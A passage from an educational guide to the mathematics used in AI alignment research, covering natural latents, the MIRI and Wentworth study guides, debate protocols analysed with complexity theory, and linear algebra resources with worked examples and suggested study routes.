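for all their values. Information theory measures the dependence between two variables by their mutual information, which is the KL divergence from the joint distribution to the product of the separate ones. It is 0.22 nats for the two flips, and zero once we know the coin.

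In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. The graph here has an arrow from the coin to each flip, and knowing the common cause makes its effects independent. Knowing a common effect can make independent causes dependent. If we flip two fair coins and ring a bell when they match, the flips are independent, but anyone who hears the bell can work out the second flip from the first. Courses on causality teach rules for reading such facts off larger graphs.

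Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use conditional independence to define summaries that different agents could share. A latent is a variable that nobody observes directly, such as which coin it is. A natural latent over several parts of a system satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: the parts are independent given the latent.
- Redundancy: any one part gives as much information about the latent as all the parts together.

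Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Distant chunks of the gas all have the same temperature, and once we know it, we learn nothing about the details of one chunk by examining another.

The coin satisfies mediation but fails redundancy for single flips. After one head, the probability that the coin favours heads is 90%. A second head raises it to 98.8%, and a tail lowers it to 50%, so the second flip adds information. With two groups of five flips, the majority in either group identifies the coin correctly 99.1% of the time, so redundancy nearly holds. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (Wentworth, 2024) uses two groups of 1,000 rolls of a biased die, which give a much better approximation.

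Each condition is easy to satisfy without the other. A full record of the first group of flips mediates because it leaves nothing about that group uncertain, but nobody can recover it from the second group. A constant is redundant because its value is already known, but it doesn't make the groups independent.

In the simplest version of the main theorem, a variable Λ mediates between X and Y, and we can calculate a variable M exactly from X alone and also from Y alone. The theorem is that Λ determines M. To prove it, we fix a value of Λ and let q be the probability that M equals some value m. The calculation from X gives m with probability q, and so does the calculation from Y. X and Y are independent once Λ is fixed, so the probability that both calculations give m is q². But both give m exactly when M equals m, which has probability q. Therefore q = q², so q must be 0 or 1, and M has only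 one possible value once Λ is fixed.

If two agents each have a natural latent of this exact kind over the same parts, each latent determines the other, so a translation between them exists even if the agents use different names and units. The theorem doesn't establish whether the concepts in a trained network are natural latents, which has to be tested by experiment.

Wentworth and Lorell prove a more general theorem that allows for approximation. In the coin example, the two majorities disagree about 1.7% of the time, so no variable can be calculated exactly from both groups in the way the short proof requires. The general proof has to bound how much such errors can weaken the conclusion, and Wentworth and Lorell use graphs to do this. As an exercise, a reader proved the theorem again using information theory and published the proof as *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic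 terms*. Other learners could do the same, since proving a known theorem in a different mathematical language quickly shows them which steps they haven't understood.

### The MIRI research guide

The first version of Soares's guide appeared in November 2014, replacing an earlier list of recommended courses by Louie Helm (MIRI, 2014). The guide served a research programme that looked for solutions in principle, often assuming unlimited computing power, before anyone tried to build them. Soares writes that this research looked much more like pure mathematics than software engineering.

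The guide starts with set theory, computability and logic, and probability. Its books include Halmos's *Naive Set Theory*, Boolos and colleagues' *Computability and Logic*, and Jaynes's *Probability Theory*. The current version also covers statistics, machine learning and general AI. After the basics, readers are supposed to choose one research topic and study it in depth:

| Topic | Question | Mathematics |
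|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How can an agent learn about a world that contains it? | computability, probability |
| Decision theory | What would happen if the agent acted differently? | decision theory, game theory, provability logic |
| Logical uncertainty | How likely is a mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted? | probability, logic |
| Vingean reflection | When can an agent trust a more intelligent successor? | first-order logic |
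| Corrigibility | How can an agent have no incentive to resist correction? | utility functions |
| Value learning | How can an agent learn what people want? | utility functions, voting theory |

In this guide, linear algebra is only an optional extra, alongside topology, category theory and type theory. Someone following it would start with almost entirely different mathematics from someone following Nanda's advice for interpretability.

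Soares tells readers to skip what they know, switch topics if one bores them, and replace any book they dislike. The last piece of advice may be useful as early as the first book, by Halmos. David's *Book Review*, which starts a series on the books in the guide, calls it good but too terse to recommend as a first book on set theory.

MIRI has added notes to the guide but changed it only lightly since 2015. In 2019, it began sending newcomers first to "Embedded Agency", an introduction to its agent foundations research, and suggested Garrabrant's fixed-point exercises to anyone who wanted a problem set. In 2022, it added that it was hiring less and wasn't running its workshops.

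MIRI then changed direction. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) announced more work on communications and a new technical AI governance team. Two months later, MIRI (2024) reported that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time, because AI was advancing so fast. In November 2025, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an example of an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence. MIRI's June 2026 newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch*, listed six new papers by the same team. Technical alignment research continues at MIRI, but Gretta Duleba, who left around the start of that year, describes it in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* (2026) as a much smaller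 part of the work than it used to be.

MIRI's stated reason was about time, and it didn't claim the mathematics was wrong. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee says that many of the team's ideas have become foundational to discussions of agency, though a colleague's opinion is weak evidence. The guide no longer leads to a job at MIRI, but it is still a reasonable way to learn what the questions are and which mathematics they need. Before trying to solve an open problem from the list, a learner should look for more recent papers on its topic.

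### Wentworth's study guide

Wentworth's *Study Guide* is for students who want to do research like his, which borrows models from many fields to understand agents. It therefore covers far more applied mathematics than Soares's guide:

| Subject | Wentworth's advice | In Soares's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Linear algebra | the main tool for anything with many dimensions; Boyd's lectures on linear dynamical systems, after one or two courses | optional |
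| Convex optimization | Boyd's course | absent |
| Bayesian probability | Jaynes, at least chapters 1–4 and 20 | Jaynes, among the basics |
| Causality | Pearl's books, or Koller and Friedman | a book on probabilistic inference |
| Information theory | a set of MIT lectures, with Cover and Thomas for reference | no section of its own |
| Economics | a first course in microeconomics, then market models | only game theory |
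| Game theory | Rasmusen on games with unequal information, and Schelling's *Strategy of Conflict* | Tadelis, which Soares hadn't read |

Wentworth needed several courses and three textbooks to learn linear algebra well, so other learners may also find that one course isn't enough. Of the sources he used, he strongly recommends only Boyd's lectures.

Economics is on the list because it has mathematical models of many agents at once. In one of Wentworth's exercises, several economists bring goods to trade in a bar, and the reader computes the equilibrium from their utility functions. The smallest case has two people. Ann has four apples, Ben has two loaves, and both have the utility ln(apples) + ln(loaves). Maximizing this with a Lagrange multiplier for the budget shows that each spends half their wealth on each good. If a loaf costs p apples, Ann keeps two apples and Ben, whose loaves are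 worth 2p apples, buys p apples. There are four apples in total, so 2 + p = 4 and p = 2. Each ends up with two apples and one loaf. With many people and goods, the equations are harder to separate, and convex optimization becomes useful.

Wentworth says that alignment theorists must be comfortable writing proofs. Universities often teach this skill in a first course on real analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus, but he considers the rest of that course mostly useless in practice. He would rather students practise proofs in other subjects and learn the useful parts of analysis when a course such as mathematical finance requires them.

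He also warns against fields that advertise extreme generality but are rarely useful, and says much high-level mathematics is like this. He tests each new tool on one of 10 to 20 hard problems he keeps in mind. Soares is more favourable to category theory, which he says makes it easier to carry tools between fields, though he doesn't think it is necessary either.

One commenter on Wentworth's guide objected that real analysis, abstract algebra and topology are the foundations of all higher mathematics, and that serious work in probability needs measure theory. Whether a student needs these subjects depends on the research. The natural latents proof above needs only finite sums if the variables have finitely many values. Infra-Bayesianism requires functional analysis, so a student who has avoided analysis will have to learn it.

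Neither guide is enough to bring a reader to current research. Duleba had a strong background in computer science when she began working full-time with Wentworth on natural abstractions in January 2026. She has spent more of the year studying than developing new ideas, and a few hours of his explanations give her about a week of material. She found that much of it was material he had never properly written down.

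### A debate about 1,024 numbers

Alignment researchers use computational complexity to study what a weak judge can learn from two strong debaters. For example, suppose the true total of a list of 1,024 numbers is 51,200. The judge has time to look up one number and do a few additions, but not to add up the whole list. Debater A claims that the total is 51,207, and debater B disputes it.

A has to state the totals of the two halves of the list, and the judge checks that they add up to 51,207. The true totals add up to 51,200, so at least one of A's must be wrong. B picks a half with a wrong total, and A has to split it in the same way. The disputed part shrinks from 1,024 numbers to 512, then 256, and after ten rounds to a single number. By then, A might be claiming that the 700th number is 57. The judge looks it up, finds 50, and rules for B. The judge does ten additions and one lookup instead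 of 1,023 additions.

We can prove that this always works by induction, which means showing that a claim holds for the smallest case and that each case implies the next. The claim is that B can win if A's total for a block is wrong, and A can win if it is right. For a block of one number, the judge checks the total directly. If the claim holds for blocks of some size, it also holds for blocks twice as long. When A's total for the longer block is wrong, at least one of the totals A gives for its two halves is wrong, and B wins by picking that half. When the total is right, A gives the true totals for both halves and wins whichever one B picks. Doubling the list adds one round, so a list of about a million numbers needs 20 rounds.

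Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate as a way to supervise AI in 2018, used complexity theory to show how much it could help a judge. Complexity theorists group problems by the resources needed to solve them. A problem is in P if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. It is in NP if someone with that much time can check a "yes" answer once an adviser has supplied the right evidence. It is in PSPACE if the memory needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, even if solving it takes an enormous amount of time. They proved that a judge limited to P can settle any question in PSPACE by watching a debate between perfect players. With a single adviser, the judge could settle only questions in NP, which most theorists believe is a smaller class.

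The reason is that a debate has the structure of a game. B wins the argument about the sum if, for every way A can split the total, there is a reply B can make such that, for every further split, there is another reply, and so on. Deciding whether such a chain of "for every" and "there is" statements is true is one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, and every other problem in the class can be translated into it.

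Unlike perfect players, real debaters may not know every partial sum. In an argument with 100 steps, B may be sure that there is a mistake without being able to find it, and A may not know where it is either. Theorists call this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses the problem with a method in which A breaks the argument into steps and B estimates the probability that each step is correct. If B gives every step 99%, and mistakes in different steps are independent, the probability that the whole argument is correct is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To defend the argument, A has to show where B's estimates are wrong, which requires knowing more about the steps than B does. The method's guarantee holds only for stable arguments, meaning those whose conclusion doesn't change when the estimates change slightly.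 An honest debater therefore has to find a stable argument, which may not exist for some true claims.

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and co-authors calculate how much of a debate the judge has to read. For a computation of s simple operations, roughly log₂ s bits are enough, so doubling the computation adds about one bit, much as doubling the list of numbers adds one round. This result again assumes that the debaters play perfectly, and none of these theorems shows that training will produce such debaters.

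To follow the 2018 result, a reader needs a course in the theory of computation that covers NP-completeness and PSPACE, and enough practice with proofs to write the induction above unaided. The paper on obfuscated arguments also requires probability and some game theory. Calculus and linear algebra matter much less here, so a computer science student may be better prepared than a physicist.

### From mathematics to alignment

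Many people who could do this work already know more mathematics than they need, which is the opposite of most self-taught learners' problem. Andrew Critch wrote a post of advice for mathematics graduate students because more of them were asking about alignment than he and his colleagues could mentor. Critch has a doctorate in mathematics and worked at MIRI before joining Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley in 2017. The post has no visible date, but he wrote it while at CHAI, and it refers to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which closed in April 2024, as still open.

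Critch doesn't tell these students to learn more mathematics. They should first read the basic arguments about the risks of AI, in a short article by Russell and Allan Dafoe and in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Next, they should look through CHAI's bibliography and read three to ten papers that interest them. Third, they should write, either publishing on any topic at a leading AI conference or developing their own mathematical ideas for controlling very capable AI. If the writing impresses researchers at CHAI, the Future of Humanity Institute or MIRI, they should ask to visit.

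The order still makes sense, because a mathematician who hasn't read the papers can easily prove theorems that nobody in alignment needs. The list of places to visit is out of date, since one of the three has closed and another no longer has its agent foundations team. Iliad's programmes, which select for mathematical strength, are a more current way to enter the field. *AI chased me from academia*, by a physicist who moved into alignment, is for academics, especially mathematicians, who fear that AI will take over the work they love. It describes how the author learned the necessary skills and the mistakes made in the process.

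## What 3Blue1Brown, Strang and Mathematics for Machine Learning teach

People without a background in mathematics or physics need to learn the basics, and they can do most of it for free. 3Blue1Brown's *Linear Algebra* is an animated video series that can be watched in an afternoon. Gilbert Strang's two recorded courses at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) take about 150 hours each. *Mathematics for Machine Learning* (2020), by Deisenroth, Faisal and Ong, is a textbook of about 400 pages. All three cover linear algebra but leave out different topics, and only Strang's courses and the textbook make the learner solve problems.

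### Matrices that move the plane

Grant Sanderson, who runs the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown, released most of his linear algebra series in August and September 2016. He added a chapter on Cramer's rule in 2019 and one on a shortcut for eigenvalues in 2021. The 16 chapters run to about three hours. They begin with vectors, span and bases, then cover linear transformations, matrix multiplication, determinants, inverses and matrices that aren't square. Later chapters cover dot and cross products, change of basis, eigenvectors and abstract vector spaces. School algebra is enough to follow the series.

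The rest of the series depends on an animation in the third chapter, where Sanderson draws the plane as a grid and shows a matrix moving the whole grid at once. For example, the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (1, 1) moves the arrow (1, 0) to its first column, (2, 1), and the arrow (0, 1) to its second column, (−1, 1). The grid lines tilt and spread out but stay straight, parallel and evenly spaced, so these two arrows determine where every other point goes. The point (3, 2) is three steps along the first arrow and two along the second, so it moves to 3 × (2, 1) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (4, 5).

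The same picture also illustrates determinants, rank and dot products. Each unit square of the grid becomes a parallelogram with area 2 × 1 − (−1) × 1 = 3, which is the determinant. If the second column were (4, 2), both arrows would land on one line and the whole plane would collapse onto it, so the determinant would be 0 and the rank 1. An attention head in GPT-2 Small similarly maps 768 dimensions to 64. In chapter 9, Sanderson treats the dot product as a matrix with a single row, which flattens the plane onto a number line. A linear probe is a single-row matrix with a threshold on that line.

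The series' biggest gap for interpretability is the SVD, which has no chapter. The animation comes close to showing it. A circle of radius 1 drawn on the grid becomes an ellipse, whose longest and shortest radii are the singular values. For the matrix above, they are about 2.30 and 1.30, which multiply to 3, the determinant. The chapter on eigenvectors can't substitute for one on the SVD, because this matrix turns every arrow off its original line and so has no real eigenvectors. The series also lacks least squares and the pseudoinverse.

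The other gap is practice. The channel's website has written versions of many lessons, often with interactive elements, but the linear algebra page lists no problem sets. The University of Gothenburg's *Essence of linear algebra* describes a graduate course in mathematics for researchers that uses the videos as supporting material and adds student activities. Someone learning alone has to invent their own activities. For example, they can pause before each animation, calculate where a few points should go, and check the answer in NumPy, the standard Python library for matrices.

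Sanderson's 2017 calculus series has 12 videos and takes about three hours. It explains derivatives, the chain rule, integrals and Taylor series well, but nearly always for functions of one variable, so it doesn't teach gradients. Viewers learn about those from his neural network series, whose first four videos, also from 2017, explain gradient descent and backpropagation using a small network that reads handwritten digits.

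In 2024 Sanderson added three videos on transformers. The first follows a text from tokens to next-token probabilities. The second explains attention, and in it he splits the value map into two thin matrices and points out that this limits its rank. The third covers how the MLP layers might store a fact and ends with superposition. Together they take about an hour and a quarter, and they are probably more useful than the whole calculus series for someone heading towards interpretability.

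### Strang's four subspaces

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Linear Algebra* (18.06SC, 2011) adapts Strang's undergraduate course for people studying alone. It has 35 lecture videos and 36 short videos of teaching assistants solving problems, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Related Resources*. The problem sets and exams come with solutions. Everything is free except Strang's textbook, *Introduction to Linear Algebra*, which is only suggested reading.

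Students should be comfortable with vectors, matrices and three-dimensional coordinates before starting Strang's course, though he reviews them. MIT requires its own students to take multivariable calculus first, but MIT OpenCourseWare tells other learners that they don't need calculus for this subject. MIT expects the course to take about 150 hours, more than half of it spent on preparation and assignments, which learners miss if they only watch the lectures.

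Strang starts with systems of equations, written Ax = b, and asks for which b a solution exists. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 6). Multiplying it by (p, q) gives p × (1, 3) + q × (2, 6), or (p + 2q) × (1, 3), so every output is a multiple of (1, 3). These multiples make up the column space of A, and a solution exists only if b is one of them.

The column space is one of four subspaces that Strang attaches to every matrix, and the first third of the course leads up to them. The row space contains all combinations of the rows, and the null space contains the vectors that the matrix turns into zero. The left null space contains everything perpendicular to the column space. All four have a direct meaning for the OV matrix of an attention head:

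| Subspace | For rows (1, 2) and (3, 6) | For an OV matrix of rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Row space | multiples of (1, 2) | the 64 dimensions the head reads |
| Null space | multiples of (2, −1) | the 704 dimensions it ignores |
| Column space | multiples of (1, 3) | the 64 dimensions it writes to |
| Left null space | multiples of (3, −1) | the 704 dimensions it never writes to |

The second unit begins with orthogonality. The row space is perpendicular to the null space, and in this example 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. Now let b be (4, 2), which isn't a multiple of (1, 3), so the equations have no solution. The closest point to b in the column space is its projection. The dot product of (4, 2) and (1, 3) is 10, and the squared length of (1, 3) is also 10, so the projection is (1, 3) itself. The remainder, (3, −1), lies in the left null space. Least squares, the usual way of fitting a line to data,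 is this calculation with more rows.

Determinants and eigenvalues come next, and the SVD comes in the third unit. The SVD gives perpendicular unit vectors for all four subspaces at once. In the example, the matrix turns the unit vector along (1, 2) into √50 (about 7.07) times the unit vector along (1, 3), and it turns (2, −1) into zero. A learner who has followed the four subspaces will find little new in the SVD except the singular values.

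The drawback of Strang's course is the order of its topics. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Calendar* for his 2010 class lists the SVD in session 31 of 40 and the choice of basis in session 34. These are two of the topics that interpretability uses most, and someone who gives up two-thirds of the way through will have met neither. Several of the first eight lectures cover elimination (row reduction), which alignment work hardly uses.

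A learner with little time could take 12 of Strang's lectures. Five are from the first ten and cover the geometry of equations, matrix multiplication, the column space, bases and the four subspaces. The other seven cover orthogonal subspaces, projections, least squares, eigenvectors, symmetric matrices, the SVD and change of basis. A few steps refer to elimination, so it helps to solve one small system by hand first.

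### What 18.065 adds

In 2017, Strang launched a second course, 18.065, on matrix methods for data analysis, signal processing and machine learning. MIT put recordings from spring 2018 online in 2019. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Syllabus* lists 18.06 as the prerequisite and Strang's *Linear Algebra and Learning from Data* (2019) as the textbook. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Instructor Insights*, students met three times a week for 39 sessions and spent 12 hours a week on the course, or about 156 hours in total.

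Every lecture has problems matched to readings in the textbook. Unlike the 18.06SC site, this one doesn't list solutions, so people working alone have to check their answers with software or with somebody else. Two of the 36 numbered lectures took place at the computer and have no video.

The course reviews linear algebra quickly and then covers material that 18.06SC leaves out. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Calendar* lists lectures on momentum, stochastic gradient descent, the structure of neural networks and backpropagation. The textbook sections listed beside them also cover Lagrange multipliers, Newton's method and Adam. The course covers ordinary and convolutional networks but not transformers, which were a year old when MIT recorded the lectures.

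Judging by the lecture titles in Class Central's *Matrix Methods in Data Analysis, Signal Processing, and Machine Learning*, eight lectures are enough for interpretability. Lectures 1, 3 and 4 review the column space, orthonormal columns and eigenvectors. Lecture 6 covers the SVD, and lecture 7 proves that keeping the largest singular values gives the best low-rank approximation. Lecture 8 covers norms, which measure the size of a vector, and lecture 9 covers least squares.

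The eighth is lecture 11, on finding the smallest x that satisfies Ax = b. It is easy to overlook, but it comes closest to explaining why sparse autoencoders work. The equation x + 2y = 5 has infinitely many solutions. The solution with the smallest squared length, (1, 2), uses both variables, while the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, (0, 2.5), uses only one. This is why the penalty in a sparse autoencoder tends to leave most strengths at zero.

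A learner who wants to understand training should add lectures 21 to 23 and 25 to 27. MIT's *Matrix Methods in Data Analysis, Signal Processing, and Machine Learning* (2023) is a later version by Steven Johnson. He has posted his handwritten notes publicly, but only people at MIT can watch the recordings.

### A textbook in two parts

*Mathematics for Machine Learning*, by Deisenroth and colleagues, is for people who want to read machine learning textbooks but get stuck on the mathematics. Cambridge University Press published it in April 2020. The PDF is free, and the printed version cost £37.99 in 2024. Readers should have seen derivatives, integrals and vectors in two or three dimensions at school.

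Part I of *Mathematics for Machine Learning* teaches the mathematics in six chapters and about 230 pages: linear algebra, analytic geometry (lengths, angles and projections), matrix decompositions, vector calculus, probability and continuous optimization. Part II introduces models and data, then applies the mathematics to linear regression, PCA, Gaussian mixture models and support vector machines. Linear regression and PCA are useful background for interpretability and influence functions. Most readers interested in alignment can skip the last two chapters, on Gaussian mixtures and support vector machines, because these methods rarely appear in the work this reference describes.

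The SVD section is a fair test of how dense the book is. In a draft from December 2019, Deisenroth and colleagues state the theorem for matrices of every shape before they give any example. In a margin note, they advise readers to review basis changes, orthogonal matrices and orthonormal bases, which the book covers up to 70 pages earlier. They then explain the geometry, take about two pages to show why the decomposition always exists, and work through an example.

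The example uses the matrix A with rows (1, 0, 1) and (−2, 1, 0). It first computes AᵀA, which has rows (5, −2, 1), (−2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The next line gives the eigenvalues of AᵀA, 6, 1 and 0, and three eigenvectors, without showing the derivation. To check the eigenvalues, a reader has to set the determinant of AᵀA − λI to zero, which gives λ³ − 7λ² + 6λ = 0, or λ(λ − 1)(λ − 6) = 0. The singular values are the square roots of the nonzero eigenvalues, √6 and 1.

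It is quicker to use the smaller matrix AAᵀ. Its rows are (2, −2) and (−2, 5), so its eigenvalues add up to 7 and multiply to 6, which means they must be 6 and 1. Deisenroth and colleagues leave the proof that AᵀA and AAᵀ always share their nonzero eigenvalues to an exercise at the end of the chapter. Filling in such steps might slow a reader to three pages an hour, but a reader who skips them will learn only about as much as from a video.

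In the next, more helpful example, three people rate four films, two science fiction and two French, and the table of ratings has singular values of 9.64, 6.36 and 0.71. The first pair of singular vectors picks out science fiction and the people who like it, and the second picks out the French films. The squared singular values are 93.0, 40.5 and 0.5, so the third direction accounts for only 0.4% of the total, and dropping it changes one person's rating of *Star Wars* from 5 to 4.78. Interpretability researchers apply this kind of reasoning to attention heads. The numbers in the first pair of vectors are all negative, which puzzles many beginners, but the sign has no meaning by itself because flipping it in both vectors leaves their product unchanged.

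The draft also contains mistakes. It says that the singular values of A equal the nonzero eigenvalues of AᵀA, but in its own example the singular values are √6 and 1, while the eigenvalues are 6 and 1. It also says that the SVD and the eigendecomposition are the same for symmetric matrices. That fails for the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which has eigenvalues 1 and −1 but two singular values of 1. Old drafts are still on course websites, but the authors keep correcting the PDF on the book's own site, so that is the one to download.

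Part I of the book has pen-and-paper exercises, and Part II has programming notebooks. The American Institute of Mathematics recommends the book but calls its exercises limited, and points to an online collection of more exercises with solutions. Readers have also published their own solutions, including ilmoi, who studied the book alone, shares worked solutions in *Mathematics for Machine Learning (MML Book)*, and found Gaussian mixtures particularly tricky.

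Deisenroth and colleagues arranged *Mathematics for Machine Learning* so that people can start with either the foundations or an application. They admit in the introduction that readers who start with the foundations tend to forget definitions they have no use for yet. Readers who start with an application know why they need each concept, but may use words they don't understand. Someone studying alignment can easily try the second approach by picking a paper, listing the unclear terms and looking them up in the book's index.

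People often confuse the book with Imperial College London's *Mathematics for Machine Learning Specialization*, a set of three Coursera courses on linear algebra (19 hours), multivariate calculus (18 hours) and PCA (21 hours). The courses total 58 hours, although the Coursera page also lists a completion time of four weeks at ten hours a week. Deisenroth is one of the instructors. The specialization has no course on probability or optimization.

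The linear algebra course is easier than the book. According to Class Central's *Mathematics for Machine Learning*, students write code to rotate images of faces and to find the eigenvectors behind PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. A Coursera subscription usually costs $399 a year, according to Imperial College London's *Mathematics for Machine Learning*. That seems expensive when the book and Strang's courses are free, but it may be worth it for people who need deadlines and graded assignments to keep going.

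### Which concepts each of them covers

The table compares the three sources with the mathematics that alignment work uses. Its numbers refer to chapters for 3Blue1Brown, lectures of 18.065 for Strang, and sections for *Mathematics for Machine Learning*.

| Concept | 3Blue1Brown | Strang | Deisenroth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises | no problem sets | both courses; solutions for 18.06SC only | on paper in Part I, notebooks in Part II |
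| Basis and change of basis | 2, 13 | 18.06SC | 2.6–2.7 |
| Rank and null space | 7, 8 | 18.06SC; 1 | 2.6–2.7 |
| Dot product | 9 | 18.06SC | 3.2 |
| Projection and least squares | no | 18.06SC; 9 | 3.8, 9.4 |
| Eigenvectors | 14, 15 | 18.06SC; 4 | 4.2 |
| SVD and low-rank approximation | no | 18.06SC; 6, 7 | 4.5–4.6 |
| Sparse combinations | no | 11 | only in passing |
| Chain rule and backpropagation | calculus and neural network series | 27 | 5.2–5.6 |
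| Hessian | no | 21 | 5.7 |
| Gradient descent | neural network series | 21–23, 25 | 7.1 |
| Lagrange multipliers and convexity | no | 21, 24 | 7.2–7.3 |
| Bayes' rule | separate video | no | 6.3 |
| Maximum likelihood | no | no | 8.3 |
| Cross-entropy and KL divergence | separate video on entropy | no | not in the draft's index |
| Central limit theorem | separate video | no | not in the draft's index |
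| Confidence intervals | no | no | not in the draft's index |
| Transformers | neural network series | no | no |

Strang and Mathematics for Machine Learning cover nearly all the linear algebra in the table. The gaps are in the bottom rows. A person could finish all three resources and still not know what a KL divergence is or how to put an error bar on an evaluation, which people working on reinforcement learning and evaluations need first. Lambert's book on reinforcement learning from human feedback and Miller's paper on error bars fill these gaps better than a general probability course would, because they leave out most of what alignment work doesn't use.

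### Axler, Boyd and Jaynes

Three other authors often appear on reading lists for alignment, and each is good for a different weakness.

Sheldon Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right* is for people who can calculate but can't write proofs. Nanda and Smith suggest either 3Blue1Brown or Axler for linear algebra, a surprising pair of alternatives because Axler's book is a university text made up almost entirely of definitions, theorems and proofs. The fourth edition is free as a PDF. Strang's course, MIT's 18.06, isn't a substitute for Axler's book because it puts more emphasis on matrix algorithms and applications than 18.700, MIT's more theoretical course, according to the MIT catalogue (2023).

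Axler leaves determinants until the end and proves results about eigenvectors without them. His short proof that eigenvalues exist uses the fact that in an n-dimensional space, the n + 1 vectors v, Av, A²v, ..., Aⁿv can't be linearly independent, so some nontrivial combination of them is zero. That combination is a polynomial in A applied to v, and factoring the polynomial gives an eigenvalue.

For the matrix A with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) and v = (1, 0), the vectors v, Av and A²v are (1, 0), (3, 1) and (10, 6). Since (10, 6) = 6 × (3, 1) − 8 × (1, 0), we have A²v − 6Av + 8v = 0, which factors as (A − 2I)(A − 4I)v = 0. The vector (A − 4I)v is (−1, 1), and A − 2I maps it to zero, so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. In general the factors may involve complex numbers, which is why some real matrices have no real eigenvectors. Someone who enjoys this argument will probably enjoy the book,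 but it isn't needed just to run an SVD on an attention head.

Stephen Boyd's books and courses are for people who want applications and optimization. *Introduction to Applied Linear Algebra* (2018), which he wrote with Lieven Vandenberghe, is free online. It is gentler than Strang and full of examples from data analysis, but it leaves out eigenvalues and the SVD, so it isn't enough on its own for interpretability. Their *Convex Optimization* (2004), also free, is the text for the course Wentworth recommends and requires solid linear algebra.

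Duality is the central idea that Boyd's course adds to a first encounter with Lagrange multipliers. In an earlier example, we found the smallest change (a, b) to an activation that raises a probe's score by 10 by minimizing ½(a² + b²) subject to 3a + 4b = 10. For any number λ, we can instead minimize ½(a² + b²) + λ(10 − 3a − 4b) with no constraint. The minimum is at a = 3λ and b = 4λ, where the value is 10λ − 12.5λ². This value is never above the constrained minimum, because the added term is zero whenever the constraint holds. Choosing λ = 0.3 therefore proves that the constrained minimum is at least 1.875, and the best choice, λ = 0.4, gives the exact minimum, 2. A researcher can use such a bound to work out the most a solution could be improved, without knowing the best solution.

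Edwin Jaynes's *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003) suits people who can use Bayes' rule but don't see why probabilities should measure belief. Jaynes derives the rules of probability from a few requirements for consistent reasoning, then applies them to testing hypotheses and comparing models.

He likes to measure evidence in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. In the earlier example of a document that might be a recipe, the prior odds were 1 to 4, or about −6 decibels. The word "simmer" was 20 times as likely in a recipe, which adds about 13 decibels. The total is 7 decibels, or odds of 5 to 1, the same 83% as before. Decibels make it possible to add up several independent pieces of evidence mentally.

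Wentworth's list includes chapters 1 to 4 and 20 of Jaynes's book, which come to about 130 pages. The rest is uneven because Jaynes never finished the book, and he spends much of it attacking standard statistical methods, including confidence intervals. An evaluator who learns only from Jaynes will understand Bayesian intervals well but won't be ready to interpret most published error bars.

Reading lists can make all this look like a sequence, with 3Blue1Brown first and Jaynes last. But few people need all of it.

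### Three routes and their hours

Two exercises in chapter 4 of *Mathematics for Machine Learning* show whether a learner needs a first course in linear algebra. The task is to find the SVD of the matrix with rows (3, 2, 2) and (2, 3, −2), then its best rank-one approximation. The singular values are 5 and 3, and both rows of the approximation are (2.5, 2.5, 0). Learners who solve both within half an hour can skip Strang's 18.06SC. Anyone who doesn't recognize the question should start with the 3Blue1Brown videos.

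The hours below are rough estimates, based on about four hours for each of Strang's lectures, including problems, and one hour for every three pages of *Mathematics for Machine Learning*. The four-hour figure is close to MIT's own average for both courses.

**A programmer who last did mathematics at school and wants to run interpretability experiments** should aim for the using level:

- Watch 12 chapters of the linear algebra series, leaving out cross products, Cramer's rule and the eigenvalue shortcut, then the calculus videos up to the chain rule and the whole neural network series. This takes about six hours, or ten with pauses to predict the animations.
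- Work through the 12 selected lectures of 18.06SC, with their problems, in about 50 hours.
- Read sections 6.1 to 6.5 of *Mathematics for Machine Learning*, on probability, in about 11 hours.
- Spend ten hours redoing the examples in PyTorch. A good last task is to compute the SVD of one attention head in GPT-2 Small and check that its rank is 64.

That makes about 80 hours, or two months at ten hours a week. Someone in a hurry could begin an interpretability tutorial after the videos and watch the lectures while working through it.

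**An engineer or computer scientist who passed the usual courses years ago and wants to modify training or attribution methods** needs to be able to derive results. Chapters 4, 5 and 7 of the book and the same sections on probability come to about 130 pages, or 43 hours. The eight lectures of 18.065 for interpretability and the six for training take another 56 hours. The book doesn't cover cross-entropy or KL divergence, so it makes sense to add ten hours for deriving the policy gradient and the loss of direct preference optimization on paper. The total is about 110 hours. Boyd's course can wait until a problem requires it.

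**A student who calculates well but has written few proofs, and is drawn to learning theory or agent foundations**, can skip the videos and both of Strang's courses and start with Axler. The first seven chapters, which end with the SVD, run to nearly 300 pages. They take about 150 hours at two pages an hour, a pace that allows for the proofs in the exercises. The chapters of Jaynes that Wentworth recommends take about 45 more. By then the student will know whether they enjoy proving things, which is worth knowing before starting measure theory or algebraic geometry. A mathematics graduate can also skip Axler and go straight to Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David on learning theory or to the papers on natural latents.

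## Watching, practising and studying with an AI tutor

The 12 lectures chosen from Strang's course take about ten hours to watch, but the first of the three routes allows 50 hours so that the learner can also do the problems. Three studies of watching and doing suggest that the other 40 hours are necessary even for a learner who follows every lecture easily, although none tested adults learning mathematics alone.

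### Watching and doing in an online course

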